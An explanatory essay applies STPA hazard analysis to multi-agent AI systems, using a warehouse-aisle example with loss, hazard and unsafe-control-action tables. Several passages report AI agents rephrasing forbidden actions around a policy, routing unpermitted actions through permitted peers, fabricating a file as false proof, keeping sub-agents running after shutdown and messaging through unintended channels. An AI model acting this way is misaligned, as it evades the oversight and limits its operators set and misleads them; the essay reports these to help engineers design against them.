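# Hazard analysis of multi-agent AI systems: unsafe interactions and outdated controller models

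## Why reliable parts can make an unsafe system

In safety engineering, hazard analysis looks for ways a system could cause harm, so that its designers can remove or control them beforehand. A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions affect each other or the same process, together with the people and ordinary software around them. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that observes, decides and acts through tools or machines. A multi-agent system can cause harm when an agent malfunctions, or when every agent does what its designers intended but their actions combine badly or one of them acts on outdated information. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and her colleagues developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers both kinds of harm.

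### Two rules and an aisle

In a constructed example, a warehouse aisle 20 m long has an entrance for robots at one end and a gate for workers at the other. Four controllers manage the aisle. A controller is anything that issues commands to keep a process within limits. A dispatch agent sends robots in, an access agent opens the gate, a monitoring agent can order a moving robot to stop, and a human supervisor oversees all three. The dispatch and access agents share a status board, which is software that records whether the gate is open and whether a robot is in the aisle. The dispatch agent may send a robot in only if the board shows the gate closed, and the access agent may open the gate only if the board shows no robot in the aisle.

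| Time | What the agents do | Actual state of the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Both read the board: gate closed, no robot | Empty, gate closed |
| 4 s | The dispatch agent sends a robot in | Robot moving, gate closed |
| 5 s | The access agent opens the gate | Robot moving, gate open |

A worker walks through the gate into an aisle where a robot is moving. Both agents followed their rules, which require them to check the board before acting but don't limit how old that check can be. The board was also correct, since the aisle was empty and the gate was closed at 0 s. An investigator would therefore find no broken part in the logs.

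### Reliability and safety

Engineers distinguish reliability from safety. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. A failure is the inability of a part, or of a whole system, to perform its intended function. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. Engineers can therefore judge a part's reliability by comparing the part with its specification, but to judge safety they have to know what happens when the parts run together among people.

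*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how the Mars Polar Lander, which involved no AI, was lost even though its legs and software both met their specifications. The software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs during the descent also produced spurious signals. This noise was normal and expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the noise as a landing and cut the engines about 40 m above the surface. Leveson calls such a loss a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident.

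Separating component failures from gaps in the requirements is useful in practice, even though in everyday speech it is fair to say that whoever wrote the requirements failed, and Leveson herself speaks of a system design error. A bearing wears out more or less at random, at a rate that engineers can measure and reduce. A gap in a specification is present on every run and causes harm whenever the right conditions occur, however good the bearings are. Improving reliability can even make matters worse. For example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure when it does.

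Research on language models has identified the same gap. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes current safety techniques as pointwise, meaning they govern how one instance of a model responds to one input. It argues that individually well-aligned models can together produce outcomes that none of them would produce alone, by amplifying or imitating each other or by coordinating in ways nobody planned. The paper proposes a research programme more than it measures these effects.

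*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are safe in isolation can form an unsafe system. The paper calls an agent safe in isolation if, running alone, it never requests a program from a forbidden set, whatever its input. It then constructs two numbered families of agents, α and β, whose members can send numbers to one another. Every agent in both families is safe in isolation, but a system made of α<sub>i</sub> and β<sub>j</sub> is unsafe exactly when i = j. The construction is artificial and does not indicate how often real agents combine in this way. It does show that buyers of AI agents cannot treat a safety certificate for each agent as a certificate for the set.

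### What a search for failures finds

Two older methods of hazard analysis start from failures in the parts. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works from the bottom up, listing the components, asking how each could fail and tracing how that failure would affect the rest of the system. For the aisle, the failures might include a dispatch agent that sends a robot although the board shows the gate open, a gate sensor stuck on "closed", and a robot whose brakes do not hold.

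Fault tree analysis is a top-down method. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top, here a person and a moving robot in the aisle together, and works back to the events that could cause it. The analyst joins these events with AND if all of them are needed and with OR if any one is enough. The lowest events are usually component failures, each with a probability, and the analyst combines these probabilities to calculate that of the top event.

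Some invented numbers show what this arithmetic leaves out. Suppose that the dispatch agent and the access agent each break their rule once in 10,000 decisions, and that the monitoring agent misses one dangerous encounter in 100. Ten robot requests and two gate requests arrive every hour, which makes twelve decisions. A dangerous encounter that goes unstopped then takes a broken rule AND a miss by the monitoring agent:

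12 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.000012 per hour

That is at most once in about 83,000 hours of operation.

The failure calculation leaves out timing. The dispatch agent takes 4 s from reading the board to acting, and the access agent takes 5 s. Even if the board changes the instant either agent acts, both will go ahead if the access agent reads it less than 5 s before the dispatch agent does or less than 4 s after, a window of 9 s. If robot requests come ten times an hour, at moments unrelated to the workers' requests, the chance that a gate request falls into such a window is 10 × 9/3,600, or one in 40. Two gate requests an hour then produce one overlap every 20 hours on average. If the monitoring agent stops 99 in 100 of these, one still gets through every 2,000 hours, about forty times as often as the failure calculation predicts.

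The count is rough (it leaves out requests that the agents turn down because the aisle is in use), and other figures would give a different ratio. But the failure calculation omits the overlap because no part failed. Making the dispatch and access agents ten times as reliable would improve the 83,000-hour figure but not the 2,000-hour one.

Leveson and Thomas trace the problem to the assumptions behind the arithmetic. Analysing components separately and combining the results works if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and affect each other in ways that can be examined pair by pair. They grant that these assumptions were close enough to true for the electromechanical systems of the past. The assumptions fail in the aisle, because what the dispatch agent can safely do depends on what the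 access agent is about to do. Leveson and Thomas add that a probability of failure requires failures to be random, and those of software and people are not. Language-model agents complicate this point a little, because their outputs vary from run to run. A tester can therefore measure an error rate, but it holds only for conditions like those of the test.

An analyst can write "gate opens on a reading taken before the robot entered" into a fault tree. The AND and OR logic would accept it, and *Engineering a Safer World* criticizes only fault trees that focus on component failure. But an analyst who goes down a list of parts asking how each could fail isn't prompted to consider an event in which none did. Leveson (2004) also accepted that models of accidents as chains of events work well for failures of physical components and for relatively simple systems. This critique comes from the people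 behind a rival method. Their handbook also claims that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison, and a reader should want to see the comparisons before accepting that.

### Control instead of failure

Leveson's alternative starts from control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of teaching slides, describes the basic loop. A controller issues control actions, or commands, to affect a controlled process, and may receive feedback about the state of that process. The controller forms beliefs about the process from the feedback and other information, and its control algorithm, the procedure it follows to decide, uses those beliefs to select the next action. The STPA literature calls these beliefs a process model, though "controller's model" is plainer. In a thermostat, the model is one temperature reading. In a language-model agent, nobody can locate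 the boundary between the model and the algorithm, but an analyst can still ask what information the agent had about the gate when it acted.

In the aisle example, the two agents' models had different flaws. When the dispatch agent sent the robot in at 4 s, its model correctly showed the gate as closed but was incomplete, because it did not include that the gate would open one second later. When the access agent opened the gate at 5 s, its model showed the aisle as free of robots, which had been false for a second. Only the access agent acted on a stale model, meaning one that was correct when acquired but no longer matched the actual state.

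*An STPA Primer* (2013), an early tutorial, describes the general danger. Where several controllers act on one process, they may issue conflicting commands because their models disagree, so a designer has to keep the models consistent with the process and also with each other. The controllers may be people, computers or a mixture. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, in an accident that killed 193 people and involved no AI, the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show their position. He could only assume that the crew had closed them. (The case also contains an ordinary lapse, since the crew member whose job it was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin.)

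Leveson built a general account of accidents, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), on the control loop. Its basic concepts are the controller's model, the safety constraint and the hierarchical control structure. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must maintain, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or, in the warehouse, that no robot moves in the aisle while a person is inside. Controllers enforce these constraints at different levels. In the warehouse, the agents control the robots and the gate, the supervisor controls the agents, and the company's management and then its regulators are further up. A mechanical lock, a maintenance routine or a law can also serve as a control. An accident happens when the controls together do not enforce the constraints adequately. A broken part can cause this, so STAMP includes the chains of failures described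 by older accident models as a special case.

The flaw in the aisle is that the constraint concerns the robot and the person together, but neither the dispatch agent nor the access agent is responsible for enforcing it. Each has a rule about a board instead. The monitoring agent comes closer to enforcing it, but it can order a stop only once a robot is moving.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies this thinking to AI, restating seven lessons from Leveson's book for people who build or govern AI systems. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe also sets out four conditions for a controller: it must have a goal, which includes the safety constraints it must enforce; be able to affect the process; be able to observe the state of the process; and have a model of the process. A human controller who relies on AI also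 needs a model of the AI's behaviour. For the warehouse supervisor, that would include knowing that the agents may act on a reading several seconds old.

Dobbe's gravest example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In his reading, the system informed decisions about families using illegitimate inputs, had no model of what a wrong accusation would do to them, and lacked safeguards. He made this diagnosis after the event, while the investigation was still going on, and it cannot show that an earlier analysis would have stopped the programme. Its strength is that it draws the system boundary widely enough to include the harm to families. Many ran up steep debts and had to sell their homes, which even a strict test of the classifier's accuracy would have missed.

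### Safe systems from unreliable agents

Conversely, *Engineering a Safer World* points out that a system with unreliable components can be safe if its design keeps their failures from creating a hazardous state. One example is fail-safe equipment, which fails into a harmless condition.

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) doubt that better training alone will make agents built on generative AI dependable. Small changes in input can produce large changes in output. An agent that rightly rejects a forbidden action may rephrase it to itself until the policy no longer seems to apply, and a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a forbidden action. People are unreliable too, and industries that depend on them have learned to change the worker's surroundings as well as the worker. Bellay and colleagues propose doing the same for agents. Designers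 would give each agent a defined role, confine its inputs and outputs to a restricted language that other software can verify, build interfaces that check whether a command is reasonable, and have critic agents watch for dangerous plans.

In the aisle, the simplest such measure would be an interlock that keeps the gate shut while a robot is inside and keeps robots out while a worker is inside. Even if either agent often misread the board, no worker would meet a moving robot. The interlock itself would have to be reliable, but it is a small device with few states, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test a language model.

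This approach works only if the system has a safe state to fall back on and a simple way to detect when to do so. A stationary robot is usually harmless, but an agent that adjusts a patient's medication may cause harm by stopping. Bellay and colleagues report no experiments, and some of their measures, especially critic agents, add more unreliable parts to the system.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about adding parts. He argued that some accidents are inevitable when components interact in unforeseen ways and are tightly coupled, so that a change in one quickly affects the others. He also argued that safety devices make matters worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal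 Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this but reply that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, when designers can also simplify and decouple systems. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers between them, and leaves enough room between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Fixed hours for robots and for workers would similarly decouple their use of the aisle, but would reduce throughput. Owners of multi-agent AI systems may not accept such a reduction, since much of the appeal of these systems lies in agents that respond to each other freely.

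### The four steps of STPA

An analyst can use STPA, which is based on STAMP, to look for the causes of possible losses before anything has gone wrong. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps, which *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) still teaches. First, the analyst and the system's stakeholders agree on which losses to prevent and which states of the system, called hazards, would lead to those losses under worst-case surrounding conditions. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback returns. Third, the analyst works out when each command would create a hazard if it were given, withheld, mistimed, stopped too soon or continued too long. For example, "Open the gate" is an unsafe command whenever a robot is moving in the aisle, whether or not anything has broken. Fourth, the analyst explains why a controller might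 give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect. In this step, the analyst would find the board reading taken at 0 s. The analyst then uses the explanations to set requirements and change the design. Controllers can be people or software. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted tools for safety analysis and treats the language model, the software that validates its output and the on-call engineer all as controllers. The hazards it identifies include a report being emailed while validation errors remain unresolved.

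## Setting out losses, hazards and who controls what

The first two steps of STPA produce a short list of outcomes to prevent and a diagram of who can prevent them. Mistakes in either one affect the rest of the analysis, because the analyst must trace every unsafe command found later to a hazard on the list and a controller on the diagram.

### Losses

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system regard as unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. In the warehouse, workers value their safety, the owner values the robots and the stock, and customers want their orders on time. The analyst numbers the resulting losses so that later findings can refer to them:

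- L-1: Death or injury of a person
- L-2: Damage to robots, stock or the building
- L-3: Late or missing orders

A loss should not name a part or a cause, so "brake failure" and "human error" don't belong on the list. The analyst should also write down any loss the stakeholders chose to leave out, such as a leak of data about workers' movements, so that nobody later mistakes the omission for an oversight. L-3 belongs in the safety analysis because, without it, an aisle that nobody can use would rank as the best.

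### Hazards and safety constraints

A hazardous state leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, but not every time. A worker at one end of the 20 m aisle and a robot moving at the other may never meet, but they will if the worker walks towards the robot without looking up. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material when the wind is carrying it away from people. The plant's designers can't control the wind, so they treat the release as the hazard.

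A hazard should describe a state of the whole system. "The agent makes an error" is a poor hazard for the aisle because it names one component and describes a possible cause. It would also exclude the case in which the worker walked in on a moving robot, since both agents had followed their rules. To correct it, the analyst asks what state such an error could cause and describes that state without mentioning the agent: "A person and a moving robot are in the aisle at the same time." This wording covers a misread board, an outdated reading, worn brakes and a worker who climbs over the gate, even if the analyst hasn't thought of any of these yet.

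Two other wordings often cause problems. "The aisle is in an unsafe state" is circular, because the list of hazards is supposed to define what "unsafe" means. "A robot is moving in the aisle" describes a state the warehouse needs in order to work.

The analyst inverts the hazard to obtain a safety constraint. The bracketed labels show which losses a hazard can lead to and which hazard a constraint prevents.

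| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| H-1: A person and a moving robot are in the aisle at the same time [L-1, L-2] | SC-1: No robot may move in the aisle while a person is inside [H-1] |
| H-2: A person cannot get out of the aisle [L-1] | SC-2: A person in the aisle must be able to leave at any time [H-2] |
| H-3: Neither robots nor workers can use the aisle for longer than the order schedule allows [L-3] | SC-3: The aisle must come back into use within the time that the schedule allows [H-3] |

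A constraint can also state what must happen once a hazard has occurred. Under SC-4, if a person and a moving robot are in the aisle together, the system must detect this and prevent contact [H-1]. SC-4 does not specify a camera or a monitoring agent, because Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a solution this early can hide a better one.

The access agent's rule for opening the gate serves SC-1 but can violate SC-2. The agent may open the gate only if the board shows no robot in the aisle, so a worker already inside can't get out once a robot enters, which is when they most need to leave.

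As a rule of thumb, Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards. An analyst who needs more detail can split a hazard into sub-hazards by asking what the system must control to prevent it. H-1 can arise because a robot enters the aisle while a person is inside (H-1.1), a person enters while a robot is moving (H-1.2), or a robot that has stopped in the aisle starts again while a person is inside (H-1.3). Neither agent's rule covers H-1.3.

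The same procedure works for systems made entirely of software. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse a generic AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. The first constraint requires them to match at all times, and the second requires the system to detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Carlucci and colleagues add a third kind of constraint for recovery after a loss, which requires halting the model, auditing what it did in the meantime and repairing the damage. Recovery constraints are especially useful for software because people can often reverse a bad change.

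Some of their other hazards fit Leveson and Thomas's criteria less well. One of them, that the AI system has more permissions than its task requires, refers to a component and reads more like a cause than a hazard. An analyst who starts from that wording may overlook the harm an agent can do with only the permissions it needs.

### Drawing the control structure

The control structure is a diagram with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. Downward arrows are commands, upward arrows are feedback, and horizontal arrows are other information passed between controllers. For the aisle, the human supervisor is at the top, the dispatch, access and monitoring agents are side by side in the middle, and the robots and the gate are at the bottom. The analyst labels each arrow with what it carries, such as "open gate" or "robot position", because labels like "command" or "data" are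 too vague to analyze in later steps.

Leveson and Thomas derive the contents of a controller's model from the safety constraints. The analyst first gives each controller responsibilities that together enforce the constraints, then lists the commands each controller needs to fulfil its responsibilities. The analyst next identifies the variables the controller's model must include for it to choose the right command, and finally a source for each variable. In their example of an aircraft's braking system, which involves no AI, one controller is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid. Its model must therefore include whether the aircraft is skidding, which can be determined from the wheel speeds.

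When the system already exists, the analyst records what is there and writes "none" where a variable has no source. The table below adds a few details to the aisle example. The monitoring agent watches through a camera, workers press a button on either side of the gate when they want it to open, and the supervisor can suspend an agent or restart a robot that has stopped.

| Controller | Responsibility | Commands | Feedback and other information | Variables its model must hold (source) |
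|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch agent | Send robots in only when nobody is inside or about to enter [SC-1] | Send robot in | Board: gate position, robot in aisle | Gate open or closed (board); person inside (none); gate about to open (none) |
| Access agent | Let workers in only when no robot is moving inside or about to enter [SC-1]; let them out at any time [SC-2] | Open gate; close gate | Board: gate position, robot in aisle. Buttons: requests to enter or leave | Robot in aisle (board); robot about to enter (none); person waiting to leave (inner button) |
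| Monitoring agent | Prevent contact if a person and a moving robot are inside together [SC-4] | Stop robot | Camera: people and robots in the aisle | Person inside (camera); position and speed of robot (camera) |
| Human supervisor | Keep the agents within their limits [SC-1, SC-2]; bring the aisle back into use after a stop [SC-3] | Suspend or resume an agent; restart a stopped robot | Board: gate position, robot in aisle. Alerts from the monitoring agent | Robot stopped, and why (alerts); person inside (none); age of the readings that the agents act on (none) |

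Five variables have no source. The most serious gap is that the dispatch agent receives no data on whether a person is inside. It relies on the gate's position instead, which is misleading once a worker has walked in and the gate has closed behind them. The board then shows a closed gate and no robot, and the dispatch agent may send one in. Faster agents would not solve this problem, because the board has no entry for people. The camera picks up the worker, but its images go only to the monitoring agent. Leveson and Thomas remark that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose flaws of this kind, where a controller can issue a command but lacks the feedback to do so safely.

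The table also shows that the dispatch and access agents work in parallel and neither can command the other. Leveson and Thomas point out that parallel controllers can react quickly and independently but may make wrong assumptions about each other, while a chain of command makes responsibilities clearer but slows the response. If the dispatch agent also controlled the gate, it would always know when the gate was about to open, but a worker's way out would then depend on the agent that sends in the robots.

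An arrow on the diagram means only that a command or feedback can be sent. The arrow from the supervisor to the dispatch agent doesn't imply that the agent will stop when the supervisor suspends it. The later steps of STPA examine what happens if it doesn't.

### What AI agents add to the diagram

An AI agent is often both a controller and a controlled process. In Carlucci and colleagues' control structure, a safety team and a software engineer can each stop the coding agent, the engineer also instructs it, and the agent writes code and runs commands on the company's codebase. The analyst therefore has to describe the responsibilities and information the agent needs as a controller, and the feedback it must send as a controlled process so that the people above it can judge what it is doing. An analyst can easily list everything an agent can do and forget this feedback.

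It is harder to tell who controls whom when agents are peers. According to Leveson and Thomas, a controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal and usually has some authority over what it controls. A high temperature reading that causes a controller to switch on a fan is therefore still feedback, even though it triggers a response. Language-model agents blur this distinction because a message from a peer can look exactly like an instruction. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, that models generally do not check the authority behind a request. An agent without permission for an action may therefore get it done by asking an agent that has permission. The analyst can draw the message as a horizontal arrow and note which commands the receiver might issue in response.

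Agents can also influence each other without sending messages. In AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, several agents shared a file system. One of them invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file whose name suggested the list was real, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A diagram showing only messages would have left out the shared file system, which sustained the false belief.

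Shared resources have a similar effect. If several agents share a daily allowance of calls to an outside service, a busy agent can use it up and leave the others unable to act. The analyst should give each shared file or resource its own box and record who reads it, who changes it and who uses it up. In the aisle example, the status board needs its own box, which should record who updates the board and how quickly.

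Authority can also move during a task, because some agents can create sub-agents and delegate work to them. The control structure may then differ from the one the analyst drew. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running, with nobody overseeing them, after the agent that created them has been shut down. The analyst can't draw a box for every future sub-agent but can draw one for the whole class, recording who may create sub-agents, which of the parent's permissions they may receive and who can stop them. If the dispatch agent could delegate routes to sub-agents, for instance, the supervisor's command to suspend it would have to reach them too.

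Finally, agents may use a channel that nobody intended. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a cybersecurity evaluation the previous month, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A control structure is poorly suited to finding such channels because it shows the commands and feedback that designers provided for. One way to compensate is to list everywhere each agent can write and everywhere each can read, and then look for overlaps. The list will be incomplete if agents can add tools or connections while they run, in which case the analyst should record who can add them.

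### Choosing the boundary and the level of detail

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. Hazards are states inside this boundary, but losses may involve people and things outside it. An analyst can therefore study a narrow system without ignoring the harm it does to others. Carlucci and colleagues count only losses to the developer and its executives. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, but argue that including society's losses would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. That argument supports limiting the number of controllers more than it supports leaving outsiders off the list of losses. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a list limited to the authorities' own losses would have omitted those of the families.

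The boundary also depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties and there is no central authority. The analyst can see and change less at each successive tier.

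| Tier | What the analyst can no longer see | What the analyst can no longer change |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Nothing that the organisation could not in principle record | Nothing that the organisation could not in principle redesign |
| Federated | The design, settings and current state of other organisations' agents; their logs, unless the agreement provides for sharing | Other organisations' agents, except through the agreement; commitments already made across the boundary, unless the other side cooperates |
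| Open | In many cases, who controls the other agent, and whether several agents belong to the same party | Anything except the organisation's own agents and what they connect to |

If the robots' supplier runs the dispatch agent, for example, the aisle is a federated system. The warehouse may then never learn that 4 s pass between the agent reading the board and sending in a robot, unless the contract requires the supplier to disclose this. The analyst still draws the dispatch agent but has to write "unknown" in several cells of its row, and can set requirements only through the contract and the shared board.

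In an open environment, the organisations whose agents interact don't even have a contract with each other. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the Gradient Institute's report, describes two responses in its summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). An organisation can restrict its agent to narrow goals with few tools and permissions, or it can let the agent deal only with others that verifiably meet the same voluntary standards. The second option needs shared infrastructure, such as registers of agents' identities, that is not yet widely established.

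Analysts can easily put a system in the wrong tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers gains an unknown agent as soon as one of them uses an AI agent. In the warehouse, this could happen if temporary workers requested access through an app and one of them let a personal AI assistant send the requests. Tiers can also differ within a company, since Reid and colleagues let "organisation" mean any unit with governing authority, even a team. If the logistics department runs the dispatch agent and site security runs the access agent, the analyst should check whether either department can inspect and change both agents in practice.

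Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a coarse diagram of what is inside the boundary and adding detail where it matters. Their aviation example treats two or three pilots as one flight crew. But two controllers need separate boxes if they can hold different information about the process or issue conflicting commands. An analyst who drew the dispatch and access agents as a single box called "warehouse AI" would miss the overlap in the aisle.

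The right level of detail depends on the purpose of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used three controllers for their STPA of the AI developer and fifteen for another analysis of the same developer. They acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different structures and find different hazards. Recording the reasons for each choice lets a reviewer see where these differences come from, though it doesn't remove them.

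### Reading published frameworks as a design

Analysts can look for missing controllers even without access to the system. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which C. H. Fleming described in a 2015 MIT thesis, works from a document that describes how a system should operate. The analyst turns the document into a control structure and checks whether each control loop is complete, whether the responsibilities cover the safety constraints and whether the controllers can coordinate.

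Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. These companies do not publish a document of this kind, so the researchers compiled one for a generic developer. Their sources included the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' risk reports, and laws in California and the European Union. They recorded who issues each command, what it acts on and what feedback returns, and wrote "absent" wherever the sources named nobody. They then compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement evidenced, violated or unknown.

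The public documents describe monitoring and technical barriers in some detail but are much vaguer about who is in charge of them. Four commands have no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

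The second gap matters because California law requires the assessment and the summaries, so outsiders would expect to be able to check who is responsible.

For other controls, the documents identify what enforces the rules but not who writes and updates them. These are access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running agents. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so a series of small exceptions could loosen the rules without anyone assessing the total effect. In the warehouse, a gate could similarly work as designed while nobody is responsible for checking whether its rule still suits the aisle.

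Carlucci and colleagues also report that an executive-level safety officer can authorise temporary internal deployment of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart with authority to reduce deployment. Their table of control relationships qualifies this finding, since it gives the same officer "scaling decisions" that include restricting the scope of deployment. The gap is clearer for a model already in use, because the documents mention a capability to pause or restrict it without identifying who would give the order.

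These gaps in the public record don't prove that there are gaps in practice, because a company may have assigned every one of these tasks internally without publishing the names. Combining several companies' documents can also hide a gap, because one company's description may supply what another left out. The researchers used a language model to help parse the material and reviewed its output by hand, but insiders would still have to check each finding against their company's actual arrangements. To close a gap in the record, a developer would need to disclose who holds the responsibility or explain why the structure works without anyone in that role.

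## Finding unsafe actions and unsafe combinations of actions

The control structure shows which commands each controller can issue. In the third step of STPA, the analyst works out when each command would lead to a hazard. The standard procedure examines one controller at a time. But two commands together put a worker in the aisle with a moving robot, so the analyst also has to examine combinations of commands. Several researchers have extended STPA to do this systematically.

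### Four types of unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas call a control action unsafe if it leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case surrounding conditions. They distinguish four types:

- The controller does not give a command when the situation requires it.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
- The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or out of order.
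- The controller stops a command too soon or continues it too long.

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. For example, if a stop order held a robot only while the monitoring agent kept sending it, the agent could cause a hazard by ending the order while a worker was still in the aisle. "Open gate" and "close gate" have no duration, so the analyst records a gate that stays open too long as a late "close gate".

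Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. They place a command with the wrong settings, such as one that sends a robot in too fast, under the type for commands that create a hazard. Their claim of completeness is plausible because it concerns only the form of an unsafe command: a controller can vary whether it gives a command, when, for how long and with what settings. An analysis that uses all four types can still be incomplete, because the analyst has to work out separately which contexts to consider.

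A well-formed statement of an unsafe action has five parts. An example is "The access agent gives the command 'open gate' while a robot is moving in the aisle [H-1.2]". Its parts are the controller (the access agent), the type (given), the command ("open gate"), the context (a robot is moving in the aisle) and the hazard (H-1.2). The context is the most important part because designers would never have included a command that was unsafe in every context, so the analyst has to say when this one is unsafe.

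Analysts often write an outcome or a cause where the context belongs. "The access agent opens the gate, causing a collision" gives the outcome but leaves out the circumstances, so analysts can't turn it into a requirement. "The access agent opens the gate when it wrongly believes the aisle is empty" gives a cause, which excludes the case where the agent knows a robot is in the aisle and opens the gate anyway, perhaps because a worker insisted. Leveson and Thomas advise describing the actual state of the system and leaving the controller's beliefs to the fourth step. This takes some discipline with language-model agents, because their logs often contain a written explanation that is tempting to copy into the table.

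The analysis should include a statement even when a safeguard already exists. The monitoring agent may stop the robot in time, but it may also miss the worker, and in either case the designers would not want the gate to open while the robot is moving.

Some agents, such as a coding agent that can run any instruction on a computer, have an unlimited number of possible commands. The analyst has to group these by effect, for example into reading a file, changing it, deleting it and sending it outside the company. Groups that are too broad hide differences that matter, so deleting a temporary file and deleting the only backup should be in separate rows.

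### The table for the aisle

The dispatch agent has one command and the access agent has two. None of the three has a duration, so the table has no column for commands that stop too soon or continue too long. The letter *x* stands for a limit the designers still have to set.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch agent: send robot in | UCA-1: while robots are waiting and the gate stays shut to workers [H-3] | UCA-2: while a person is inside [H-1.1]<br>UCA-3: while the gate is open [H-1.2] | UCA-4: too early, before the gate has finished closing [H-1.2] |
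| Access agent: open gate | UCA-5: while a person inside is waiting to leave [H-2] | UCA-6: while a robot is moving in the aisle [H-1.2] | UCA-7: too late, more than *x* seconds after a person inside asks to leave [H-2] |
| Access agent: close gate | UCA-8: while a robot is entering and the gate is open [H-1.2] | UCA-9: while a person is standing in the gateway [no hazard listed] | UCA-10: too early, before a person who is leaving has reached the gate [H-2] |

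UCA-9 could injure someone, but none of the three hazards covers it. Leveson and Thomas treat such an entry as a sign that the list of hazards is incomplete. The analyst should go back to the first step and add H-4: The gate closes on a person [L-1].

The analyst then inverts each entry to get a constraint on the controller. UCA-2 becomes "The dispatch agent must not send a robot in while a person is inside." The agent can't currently meet this constraint, because it has no information about people in the aisle and its existing rule covers only UCA-3.

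UCA-5 and UCA-6 conflict when a worker asks to leave while a robot is moving, because opening the gate may let somebody else walk in. Better reasoning or instructions would not give the access agent a safe choice, so the designers have to change another part of the system, for instance by making the robot stop before the gate opens.

The same procedure works for people. The supervisor's command to restart a stopped robot, for example, is unsafe while a person is inside [H-1.3].

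### When each command is acceptable alone

In the original sequence, the dispatch agent sent a robot into the aisle at 4 s and the access agent opened the gate at 5 s. The table covers the second command as UCA-6, because a robot was already moving. But suppose the access agent reads the board at 0 s and takes 5 s to act, while the dispatch agent reads it at 1 s and takes 4 s. Both commands then arrive at 5 s, when the aisle is empty and the gate is closed. Each agent is meant to give its command in those conditions, and none of the table's ten entries describes either command, yet a worker again walks in on a moving robot.

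The analyst has to consider the two commands together to find this case. The next table assumes an empty aisle and a closed gate, with a robot waiting at one end of the aisle and a worker at the other.

| Send robot in | Open gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nobody uses the aisle, which becomes H-3 if it goes on too long |
| Yes | No | The robot passes safely |
| No | Yes | The worker enters safely |
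| Yes | Yes | H-1: the worker and a moving robot are in the aisle together |

The effect of each command depends on the other. Sending the robot is right if the gate stays shut but dangerous if it opens. The first row matters too, because two very cautious agents could keep giving way to each other until the orders were late.

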